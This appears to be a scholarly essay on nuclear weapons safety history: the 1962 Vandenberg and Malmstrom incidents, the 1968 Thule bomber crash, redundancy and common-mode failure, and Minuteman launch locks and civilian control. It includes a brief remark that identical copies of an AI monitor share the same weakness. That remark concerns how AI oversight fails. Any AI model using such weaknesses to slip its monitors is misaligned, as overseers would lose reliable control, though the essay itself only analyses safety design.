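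Self-interest adds very little to an explanation of the Vandenberg launch. No one has shown that any unit needed the test to go ahead that morning, and postponing it would have done almost no harm. Routine and narrow attention, the first of Sagan's two ideas about organizations, are enough to explain the launch. At Malmstrom, by contrast, the officers knew they were bypassing a safety rule, and whoever altered the evidence knew what it would have revealed. A better checklist, such as one requiring someone to review every scheduled test when an alert begins, might have stopped the Vandenberg launch. It would not have stopped the wing at Malmstrom from carrying out its commander's order or prevented anyone from falsifying the record afterwards.

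According to Phillips, a second test launch on 26 October, of a Titan II from Florida, briefly worried the operators of a warning radar in New Jersey until they could plot its course. Afterwards the military ordered that radar sites be told of test launches in advance. But Sagan reports that the procedures behind the Vandenberg launch, the Malmstrom violation and a false report of a missile heading from Cuba to Florida did not change. The Florida launch was probably easier to learn from because the people it alarmed were on the American side and could complain at once, and because fixing the problem did not require anyone to confess. According to Bowlus, nobody investigated the Vandenberg launch. Officials did eventually take the danger seriously, and delayed test flights from Vandenberg in 2013 and 2022 so that North Korea and then Russia would not misread them.

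### How punishment suppresses reporting

An organization learns from an incident only if it completes several steps. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, lists them as reporting the event, analyzing it, planning a correction, carrying it out and checking that it worked. The politics of blame interferes with reporting, and the other steps depend on it.

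Two officers might discover, an hour late, that they left a safety switch in the wrong position. Nothing has happened, and nobody else knows. If they report it, an engineer might redesign the switch, which would help every crew in the force a little, but only the two officers could be reprimanded or lose a promotion. If they keep quiet, they will very likely get away with it. So they correct the switch and say nothing, and the next crew to make the mistake does the same. Their commander, who sees few reports, concludes that strict discipline is working and becomes stricter.

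Suppose, for example, that a missile force has 50 near-misses a year and its crews report 80 percent of them, so headquarters records 40. A new commander then starts punishing the people involved, and reporting falls to 20 percent. Headquarters now records 10, a drop of three quarters, although the crews are having as many near-misses as before. Even if the true number doubled to 100, headquarters would record only 20, and the commander could claim to have halved the problem.

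Some hazards would go entirely unreported. Suppose 5 of the 50 near-misses involve the same badly designed switch, and each crew decides independently whether to report. At 80 percent reporting, the chance that headquarters hears about none of the five is about 3 in 10,000. At 20 percent, it is about 1 in 3. In practice the loss would probably be worse, because people have the most reason to hide what would get them into the most trouble, such as deliberately bypassing a launch safeguard.

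This makes official counts of nuclear incidents hard to interpret. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 minor incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, some of them intentional violations of safety rules. That is almost 300 a year, but a force that reported only 30 might be hiding more. The counts also depend on how incidents are defined. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), a conversation with a journalist who has written a history of nuclear accidents, describes categories that include damage to a weapon ("Bent Spear") and its loss, theft or seizure ("Empty Quiver"). The Malmstrom case fits neither of these because nobody damaged or lost a weapon there.

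Units can also agree, more or less openly, to ignore a violation. Blair writes that Minuteman crews regularly slept on duty, although a safety rule required two alert people to watch each other, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. The Association of Air Force Missileers' *The Minuteman Missile Combat Crew Member* describes the early practice in milder terms, saying that one officer could "rest" on the bunk in the control center and that people avoided the word "sleep".

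### Reporting without penalties

If fear of punishment keeps people quiet, an organization can try removing the punishment. American civil aviation has done this since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of unsafe events, but pilots had reason not to confess to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA finds out some other way. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received well over a million reports.

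That number shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when doing so is safe, which is a serious challenge to Sagan's pessimism. It doesn't show how many accidents the reports have prevented, because airliners have become safer for many other reasons over the same period. ESReDA also takes the hopeful view in its guidelines that industries with long experience of incident reporting have found ways around the obstacles.

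SAC would have found this system hard to copy, although it already received many reports about readiness. Simpson and Hillebrand describe a missile squadron in Idaho that had to notify the command post every time a missile went off alert, several times a day, even if a crew had only lowered a work platform for a routine inspection. From those messages, SAC could learn how many missiles it could launch, but not which rules people had bent to keep them ready. During the crisis, the same squadron used "workarounds" that the manufacturer would probably not have recognized, including piano wire to make sure that a valve opened.

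A nuclear version of the aviation system would have needed a recipient outside SAC, with security clearances and no say in anyone's promotion. It would also have needed a way to share what it learned. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) notes that secrecy often kept necessary information even from the engineers responsible for weapon safety. Anonymity would also have been difficult. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace once NASA has removed the name, but Malmstrom had only one working control center in October 1962, and any report about its controls would have pointed to a handful of officers.

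The aviation rules cover only unintentional violations, so they would not have protected the men at Malmstrom. A nuclear command has good reason to set the same limit, since promising not to punish deliberate bypasses could encourage more of them. But the command could protect a junior officer who reports that a superior has ordered one.

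## The bomber over Thule and the limits of backup systems, 1968

Unlike the officers at Malmstrom, who bypassed a safeguard, SAC added one at Thule Air Base in northwestern Greenland, which was Danish territory. For about six years, it kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling above a radar station there to confirm that the station had not been destroyed.

### Two ways to watch one radar

Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, three radar stations built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radars were meant to alert NORAD and SAC at least 15 minutes before the missiles hit. SAC's alert bombers needed about that long to get ready for takeoff.

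A dead line from Thule could mean a broken cable or a destroyed radar, and an enemy planning a surprise attack would have good reason to destroy the radar first. Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that NORAD therefore placed "bomb alarm" sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC also sent a B-52, whose crew would warn SAC headquarters directly if an attack knocked out the station, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). Sagan says SAC added the bomber because it wanted to be certain that its warning was accurate and to control the means of warning itself.

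The crew needed only a view of the base and a radio for its job. The plane carried bombs because SAC took it from its airborne alert force, which was already flying armed. Kristensen reports in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* that this force had up to twelve bombers in the air at a time, and that the plane over Thule usually carried four thermonuclear bombs.

SAC had legitimate reasons to want another source of warning. The newspaper report *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) describes an incident before dawn one day in late 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Lights on a board at SAC headquarters indicated trouble with the radar stations. Officers tried to call the air defense headquarters in Colorado and found those lines dead too. General Power ordered every alert bomber to the runway. After about four minutes the lines came back. SAC had duplicate and even triplicate circuits,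 which in theory could not all fail at once, but they all ran through one point, and the fault occurred there.

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, a short account of the same failure, attributes it to a telephone switch in Colorado. It adds that SAC held back only because an American bomber was in direct contact with one of the radar stations. If so, the bomber did what SAC wanted it for. Fryklund does not mention a bomber and says the alarm ended because the lines came back. But the monitor mission was secret, so the Pentagon is unlikely to have told a reporter about it in 1962.

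### The crash and what it could have looked like

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 with the call sign HOBO 28 left New York State for a 24-hour mission over Thule. It carried an extra pilot so that the regular crew could rest. Before takeoff he had put foam cushions over a heating vent under a seat. Hours later, after he had taken the copilot's seat, the cabin grew cold. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Nuclear Safety* (1970), he followed approved procedure and drew very hot air from the engines to warm the cabin. The cushions caught fire. The navigator searched the lower compartment twice before he found the flames behind a metal box, and by then the crew could not put them out.

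Six men ejected safely over the base. The regular copilot, who had given up his ejection seat to the extra pilot, died trying to get out through a hatch. The abandoned bomber flew past the base, turned around and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles to the west. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

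If one of the bombs had exploded with its full nuclear force near the base, the radar would probably have gone off the air. NORAD's sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would have stopped answering. Officers in Omaha would have had three accurate signals that agreed with one another, all caused by SAC's own plane. Sagan writes that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this.

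They had reason to imagine at least the crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 accidents involving Air Force planes and nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968, more than one a year.

How close the crash came to disaster depends mostly on how safe the bombs were. The U.S. Air Force account states that their design "precluded any nuclear reaction". That claim is too confident for 1968, since engineers later worked hard to improve the safety devices inside warheads, but the design did prevent a nuclear explosion in a violent crash. A nuclear explosion at Thule would not have led automatically to war. SAC could have looked for missile tracks on its other radars, and under positive control any bombers launched by mistake would have turned back. But missiles could not turn back, and anyone who mistook the explosion for the start of an attack would have had very little time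 to reconsider.

### After the crash

Kristensen reports that SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert planes the next day. Senior Defense officials had been trying to end the program for years, according to Unredacted, and the accident gave them the chance. McNamara had proposed stopping the flights in 1966, arguing that the radars were fully working and missiles had made the bombers unnecessary. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on four planes a day. SAC assigned one of the four to Thule without telling civilian officials, who in its view had no need to know.

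Documents at the National Security Archive show that the Pentagon approved nuclear-armed flights over Greenland. But an official could approve a route across the island without knowing that one plane stayed to circle the warning radar.

The public learned even less. Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. Kristensen quotes the American embassy urging Washington to stress that the plane had been "diverted" to Thule, and this became the official story. The story spared both governments some embarrassment, but it hid that the bomber had been flying over the radar on purpose, so outsiders could not ask whether that was wise.

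Sagan reports that SAC still planned to fly nuclear-armed B-52s above the Thule radar in future crises, even after civilians had cancelled the airborne alert. But according to Kristensen's research, when SAC briefed a Danish liaison officer in December 1969, the monitor plane no longer carried nuclear weapons and its route avoided Greenland's airspace. Both accounts may be right, since Sagan describes plans for a crisis, which SAC had no reason to share with a Danish officer.

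### Three ways a backup can backfire

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could reduce security, and gave three reasons.

One limit of backup systems is common-mode failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* works through Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines. Each added engine makes it less likely that the plane will lose all power, but more likely that some engine will catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, each added guard might be working for the attackers.

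Another reason is social shirking. People who know that others are watching the same thing tend to watch less carefully, and Sagan thinks this happens even in elite military units. The last reason is overcompensation. Managers who feel better protected take more risks, for example by running more dangerous facilities, until they have offset the added safety.

Backups are much less reliable when one cause can disable them all, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, which therefore occurs 1 percent of the time. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 9 percent of the time, and all three do so at once 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 of the time,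 or about 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the original figure. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 1 percent would remain. Adding identical copies of an AI monitor would hardly help for the same reason.

Suppose that three monitors shirk because each relies on the other two, and each misses half of what he should catch. All three then miss the same event 12.5 percent of the time, which is worse than one attentive monitor who misses 10 percent. But three monitors do worse than that one only if each misses more than about 46 percent. If each misses 20 percent, together they miss 0.8 percent, which is eight times the 0.1 percent the designer expected but still much better than one attentive monitor.

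A warning system can also fail by reporting an attack that isn't happening. Suppose that each of three independent sensors has a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm. If officers act on any single alarm, the chance that they act on a false one is 27 percent. If they wait for all three to agree, it falls to 0.1 percent, though one broken sensor can then make them miss a real attack. This sensible precaution would have failed in an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule, because the explosion would have set off all the warning signals the officers were comparing.

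### The replies to Sagan

Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that do not affect one another. He added to Sagan's list that managers who need more guards in a hurry may overwork the ones they have or rush the background checks, and there was some evidence from interviews that this was happening at American nuclear plants. But he thought Sagan had shown only that more guards might do harm, not that they would.

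Much depends on how quickly shirking grows as guards are added. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
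|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, while under either of Bunn's, six are much better than one. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people have not seen their guards become useless. Sagan could answer that organizations add guards to look busy after a disaster, whether or not the guards help. But a model in which the sixth guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to zero is still hard to believe.

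Bunn also thinks adding guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. One traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

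Bunn recommended settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He acknowledged that these would be useful for studying tactics but less so for shirking, because the guards know when a test is under way. He also wanted outsiders to design the exercises, since guard forces were unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk.

In 2008 Ghaffarzadegan published a computer simulation of a site whose managers keep hiring guards until they feel secure. It supported two of Sagan's three ideas. Common-mode failure made hiring more guards backfire, because more guards meant more infiltrators. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire on its own, but it left the system in a state where infiltrators could easily do serious damage.

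These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In a conference version, Ghaffarzadegan holds the managers' capacity to supervise guards fixed while the force grows, which is why infiltration escalates. When supervision grows along with the force, security recovers, and he recommends that policy. He also assumes that guards never fall below 55 percent of full effectiveness, however many there are. Under his assumptions, twelve guards do the work of 8.4 fully effective ones, which is less than ten attentive guards would do, while twenty do the work of eleven. So shirking can make a modest increase harmful even in his model, but a manager with enough money can overcome the problem by hiring more guards. The simulation can help check whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot measure how often real guards shirk.

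Ghaffarzadegan reports that another critic, Yellman, thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis questioned whether added guards are redundant, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job, in which case the guards are more like a team than a set of backups.

The best argument for redundancy is that designers can often make the parts more independent. After the 1961 failure, the sensible response was to reroute the duplicate lines so that they no longer met, and according to Fryklund this was done. But parts can be independent with respect to one cause of failure and not another. A bomber with a radio did not depend on the telephone network, so it was a good check on a dead line, but it could not serve as a check if its own bombs exploded. An unarmed plane flying some distance from the base would have been a good check in both cases, and by 1969 SAC was using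 one.

### Structure and interest at Thule

Perrow's theory explains the fire well. Foam cushions, a cold cabin and hot air from the engines were each harmless alone, and nobody expected them to combine. The theory also explains why the larger danger was hard to see. SAC ran the bomber force to fight a war and NORAD ran the sensors to detect one, and a plane that served both purposes could create false evidence of an attack in a way that nobody in either program would have looked for. None of this required selfish motives. A commander who cared only about avoiding a mistaken war might have sent a bomber to Thule, especially after the lines went dead for four minutes in 1961.

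There is weaker evidence for Sagan's second reason, that SAC wanted to control the means of warning. A command that trusts only its own sources may be protecting its authority, or it may have learned that other people's equipment fails. SAC's later actions are easier to explain by self-interest. It fought to keep the airborne alert when the secretary of defense wanted to end it, and it kept the monitor mission secret from the civilians most likely to ask why the plane had to be armed. There is no good evidence that shirking or overcompensation played any part at Thule, so the case supports only the part of Sagan's later argument about common-mode failures.

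The bomber did not need nuclear weapons to monitor the radar at Thule. *Thule BMEWS* (1968), an American memorandum written ten weeks after the crash, insisted that disputes over storing nuclear weapons in Greenland and flying them over it must not overshadow the need for the station. SAC could have sent an unarmed plane from the beginning, though that would have left one fewer armed bomber in the air. Routine is enough to explain why it didn't in 1961. By 1966, when McNamara was questioning the whole program, an unarmed monitor would have weakened SAC's case for keeping armed bombers in the air, so SAC had an interest in not raising the subject.

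## Launch locks on Minuteman missiles and control by civilians, 1962 to 1977

SAC had hidden the purpose of its flights over Thule from the civilian officials most likely to object, and Robert McNamara eventually suspected similar concealment about the locks on Minuteman missiles. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts a January 2004 conversation in which Bruce Blair asked McNamara what he had believed about the locks in the 1960s. McNamara answered that he had personally made sure the missiles got them. Blair told him that they did, but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it.

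Blair said the combination to the launch locks on Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. Ten years after he said this, the Air Force told Congress that the combination had never been eight zeros.

### An order about weapons in Europe

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying coded locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons it had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would fire them. Popular versions of the story start with this order and often claim that it required locks on every American nuclear weapon, but it did not cover the Minuteman missiles then being installed in Montana.

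American weapons in Europe got locks first because they were close to allied soldiers and a possible battlefield. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might fire one.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to anyone who captured it. Wiesner thought the equipment available in 1962 would probably stop a deranged person and certainly deter unauthorized use by troops. Making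 a captured weapon useless was harder, since the weapon might have to destroy itself if someone tampered with the lock. He priced five programs, from $2.9 million for the most exposed weapons to $23.4 million for all of them, and Kennedy chose the largest.

Wiesner also had to reassure people who feared that a lock would leave a weapon useless in war. He pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, and the weapon would then be as ready to fire as one without a lock. But this also meant that whoever managed the codes could make the lock ineffective without touching the hardware.

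By August 1963, fourteen months after Kennedy's order, the government had still not decided whether the Minuteman needed a launch lock. That month the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision until a feasibility report was ready. An Air Force group had been studying the missile's "flexibility and safety" in 1961, according to papers in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report*. The government had made the locks on weapons in Europe a matter of the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

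SAC therefore did not disobey the June 1962 order when it left its missiles in Montana without a working lock. It may have disobeyed a later order from McNamara, but Blair's evidence for such an order is McNamara's recollection four decades afterwards.

### What the manuals show about the eight zeros

To fire a Minuteman, the crew first had to "enable" the missile, which prepared it to accept a launch command, and then turn their keys. Blair, a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, described a panel for the enabling step with a row of eight numbered dials. All eight had to be at zero, and the crew's launch checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally moved one. He wrote that SAC had chosen the zeros to get around the lock, because it worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard delaying a wartime order.

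The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Pentagon whether this was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, quotes more of the reply, in which the military explained that enabling and launching were separate processes and that the codes were not in the control centers. The reply was in the present tense, and everyone agrees that it describes how the system has worked since the late 1970s.

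In March 2015 Blair answered with documents. A technical manual in effect from June 1973 has a picture of the panel with its eight dials at zero, and gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". Crews could have dialed in something else in a war, going by that phrase, but the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code. At step 5, a crew member simply turned a switch 45 degrees to the right.

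A manual dated March 1978 shows a new normal setting of six identical symbols, and its checklist adds a step, 16A, in which a crew member dials in an unlock code before turning the switch. The 1973 manual covers the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual covers the Minuteman III, so the comparison alone does not prove that SAC changed anything in between.

SAC's history for 1977, since declassified, fills that gap. It describes a program to "eliminate" each control center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. A new panel would enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. The control centers must therefore have held the enabling code before then. This is stronger evidence than the photograph of the dials, because it comes from SAC and describes what the crews could do.

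### The former crew members who disagree

Some people who worked with these weapons still reject Blair's story. Maggelet (2019), who worked on weapon locks in Europe but not on a missile crew, calls it a myth in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* and points out that the panel has only six dials. The panel he describes matches the one in the 1978 manual, so he is probably right about the later equipment but wrong to assume that it had always been there.

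An unnamed commenter on Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*, who says he served on Minuteman crews until 1975, objects in more detail. He writes that the eight-dial panel arrived only with a modernization program that began in 1967 and took about five years to reach every base. Before that, the deputy commander flipped a switch to arm each missile. The new panel gave SAC the option of requiring a code, but SAC had not used that option by the time he left. The dials had to be set to something, so the checklist specified zeros. He adds that the prescribed setting on the airborne version of the equipment was 01234567. He saw "no loss in security" because the older missiles had needed no code.

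Nobody can verify his identity, but the National Park Service's *Missileers*, a history written for visitors to a preserved Minuteman site, also describes a row of arming switches in the early years and an unlock panel that came later. If this is right, Blair's critics have a good point about dates, because the dials that were set to zeros had not been installed in 1962. SAC may also have received a panel that could serve as a lock and never turned that function on, rather than sabotaged a working lock.

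But the same man confirms that the official setting was all zeros and that crews needed no code from outside. He and Blair disagree mostly about whether to call a number that never changes a "code". The Air Force may have relied on the same distinction in its denial to Congress. If so, the denial was literally defensible but still misleading, because crews could unlock their missiles without permission until 1977, which is presumably what the committee wanted to know.

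The 1973 checklist has no step for entering a code. This counts against another explanation, popular among commenters, that the zeros were only a starting position from which crews could dial the real code faster.

Soon after Blair's column appeared, Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who had studied these locks, raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000*. He wrote that Blair was confusing two devices. A permissive action link is inside the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled only the missile. Someone who detached the warhead would have left the panel behind. Bellovin is right about the engineering, and "launch lock" is the better name for the Minuteman device.

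Bellovin also argued that permissive action links "had nothing to do with our own launch officers" and were meant for weapons that an ally or an invading army might capture. This goes too far, since the possible purposes listed in Wiesner's memorandum include stopping a deranged individual and preventing unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces". Still, Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried that a lock might fail in wartime, and he thought Blair was right about the danger.

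A launch still took four officers in two control centers miles apart, and the two keys in each center were too far apart for one person to turn both. But Blair warned, in an article quoted in Damn Interesting's *I've Got the Same Combination on My Luggage* (2005), that crews could technically launch as many as 50 missiles with or without approval. He also complained that thousands of visitors without security clearances toured working control centers every year. A conspiracy of four carefully screened officers was unlikely on any given night, but SAC was relying on there being none on any night of the year, across a force of 1,000 missiles.

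### How a plan to save money brought in the real lock

In his 2004 column, Blair implied that his warnings had led to the change. He had written to the Air Force after leaving it in 1974, then worked through members of Congress, and in 1977 published an article with Garry Brewer on how terrorists might seize a control center. Blair concluded in the column that "the locks were activated in 1977."

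His 2015 account is less flattering to himself and better documented. SAC wanted to save money by cutting the number of Minuteman crews, under a program called Rivet Save. Until then, crews had worked tours of up to 40 hours. A former officer told the Park Service that he spent three eight-hour shifts underground, with eight-hour breaks upstairs between them, and called the schedule "horrible". A second crew had to be on site to cover the breaks. From July 1977, a single crew stayed underground for 24 hours and then went home. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a hobbyist's history of the equipment, reports that the change cut the number of crew members by a third.

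Nobody can stay alert for 24 hours, so one officer would have to sleep while the other kept watch. Crews had long done this unofficially, but SAC now wanted to schedule it officially, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. A lone officer without the unlock code could do little harm, and according to the 1977 history, SAC changed the equipment to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

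A reader of Damn Interesting who says he commanded a Minuteman crew, and who rejects the story of the zeros, also writes that the purpose was to reduce manpower. Blair's article is a less likely cause, because SAC had to design, buy and install new panels and could hardly have done so in response to something published the same year. Blair's earlier letters may have helped, though.

SAC's interest in a quick launch was for years a reason to leave the lock off, and SAC later had a reason to turn it on because it wanted a smaller payroll. SAC wrote down its reasons at the time, so the explanation does not depend on guessing afterwards which interest won, even though parochial interest could be used to explain any outcome. The case also shows that the two-person rule had some force even though crews broke it regularly. SAC could informally ignore sleeping officers, but it apparently could not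 officially permit sleep without putting another safeguard in place.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver's first book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), is about who controls nuclear weapons from day to day. Under what he calls assertive control, civilian leaders keep a tight hold on the weapons through locks, separate custody and detailed rules, which favors the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. Under delegative control, they leave the weapons and much of the discretion with the military, which favors "always". Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare nuclear-armed countries in *Pressing the Button* and write that states move back and forth between the two, depending on how urgently they think they may have to respond, on domestic politics and on how well civilians and officers get along.

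Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them, which people at a much lower level have in most countries. Before 1977, authority over the Minuteman force was assertive, since only the president could properly order a launch (apart from the emergency powers that Eisenhower had secretly given some commanders). But the crews had everything they needed to launch the missiles, so ability was delegative.

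A civilian visiting a control center could easily have missed this. In his Senate testimony, Feaver divides nuclear command into hardware, such as locks; software, meaning the rules for using them, including who holds the codes; and "wetware", the people. He thinks software usually matters more than hardware, and people more than either. Past reviews found problems more often in the rules or the people than in the equipment. In the Minuteman case, McNamara remembered the locks, but SAC decided the rules for using them, and safety depended on the people.

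The 1977 change moved the ability to launch from the crews to someone above them, but not necessarily to the president. The unlock code came from "higher authority". If SAC headquarters could send it, the code would stop crews from launching without SAC's approval, but it would not stop SAC from launching without the president's. This was a reasonable worry, because General Power, who ran SAC until 1964, had seemed unstable to some of his own colleagues, according to Bellovin.

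### Working, shirking and the price of a bypass

*Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver's later book, applies a theory from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Civilian leaders are the principal and the military is the agent. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, summarizes the central question as whether the agent is "working" or "shirking".

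In Feaver's theory, the military shirks whenever it pursues its own goals instead of what civilians want, however hard it works. Owens lists open disobedience, foot-dragging and leaks meant to undercut a policy as forms of shirking. An officer who finds a way around a safety rule is shirking too, even if he does it for national defense.

The principal has to decide how closely to watch, which costs time and money. The agent considers how likely it is that someone will catch him and what will happen then. In a simple version, a unit gains a benefit *b* from bypassing a safeguard, superiors detect the bypass with probability *p*, and detection brings a penalty *s*. The unit bypasses the safeguard when

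*b* > *p* × *s*

If *b* is 1 and *s* is 5, the unit will comply only if *p*, the chance of getting caught, is at least 0.2.

This helps explain Feaver's "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions lead subordinates to find work-arounds. Suppose a commander adds a rule so cumbersome that crews can barely do their jobs. Getting around it is now worth 2 instead of 1, and *p* has to rise to 0.4 to deter them. If the rule threatens something the crews value at 6, which is more than the penalty, they will bypass it even if they are certain to be caught. So a restriction can make a system less safe unless inspections increase along with it, and past some point inspections won't help.

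Harsher punishment can lower *p* because it discourages reporting. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the penalty is 5. The expected penalty is 1.5, so a unit that would gain 1 by bypassing the safeguard complies. If the commander doubles the penalty to 10 and frightened crews stop talking, cutting *p* to 0.08, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and the same unit starts bypassing the safeguard.

The model also implies that rewarding compliance can reduce the need for inspection. If complying brings some gain *g*, the unit bypasses the safeguard only when *b* − *g* is greater than *p* × *s*. Once *g* is as large as *b*, the unit complies even if nobody inspects it. Something close to this happened in 1977, when the lock became the condition for a smaller crew force. McNamara might have gotten his lock ten years earlier by offering SAC something it wanted in return.

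Small conveniences can motivate rule-breaking as much as grand missions can. Under present rules, one officer may nap in the control center, but both must be awake if the heavy blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that twice in 2013, once at Minot in North Dakota and once at Malmstrom, crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished both officers in each case. Closing the door takes little effort, so *b* was tiny, and the crews must have thought *p* was tiny too.

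### Was SAC shirking?

Applying the theory requires knowing what the principal wanted, which is hard to establish for the Minuteman lock. If McNamara ordered a working lock and SAC neutralized it, SAC was shirking. But if his department approved a panel whose codes would stay unused until someone needed them, SAC was following instructions, and McNamara had either forgotten the details or never heard them.

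The two sides certainly wanted different things. In documents at the National Security Archive, a witness recalled McNamara furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning of an attack while he was secretary. In 1968, the year he left office, SAC's official history suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles. Blair recalls practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a launch officer. SAC was training for a decision within minutes, so an extra code that might arrive late or garbled was a serious threat to it, and *b* was therefore large.

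The low value of *p* is harder to excuse. Feaver argues, in Owens's summary, that during the Cold War officers mostly did what civilians wanted despite disagreeing with them, because close monitoring was fairly easy and they expected punishment for shirking. President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, a popular war hero, had made a lasting impression. The Minuteman lock does not fit this argument well. Monitoring would have been very easy, since the manual with the picture of the dials was unclassified and a civilian official could have visited a control center and asked. But easy monitoring doesn't help if the principal is confident that he has nothing to look for, and in 2004 the former secretary still didn't know.

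### Professional officers and service culture

Samuel Huntington gave a different answer to the problem of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He thought the best method was "objective control", a bargain in which civilians leave professional officers alone in military matters and the officers stay out of politics and obey. He thought constant interference, or "subjective control", would make the military worse at fighting. On this view, civilians don't need to inspect every panel, because professional officers will carry out the wishes of a legitimate government.

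The safety record of the Minuteman crews fits both Huntington's theory and agency theory. Thousands of young officers sat beside missiles they were able to unlock, and none ever launched one without orders. Agency theory predicts this because almost nobody stands to gain from starting a nuclear war, so *b* is far below zero and the crews would have held back even without supervision. Only cases in which officers wanted something that civilians did not can distinguish between the two theories.

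The lock is such a case, and Huntington can explain part of it. SAC's officers acted on a professional judgment that a force unable to fire on time would not deter anyone, and they may have regarded setting a dial as a technical matter within their competence. But accepting more risk of an unauthorized launch in exchange for a faster response is a political choice about the fate of the country. Huntington's bargain depends on a clear line between military and political questions, and in nuclear command there often isn't one. Feaver also doubts that the bargain describes what happened. He finds that civilians intruded into military affairs throughout the Cold War and that the United States prevailed anyway.

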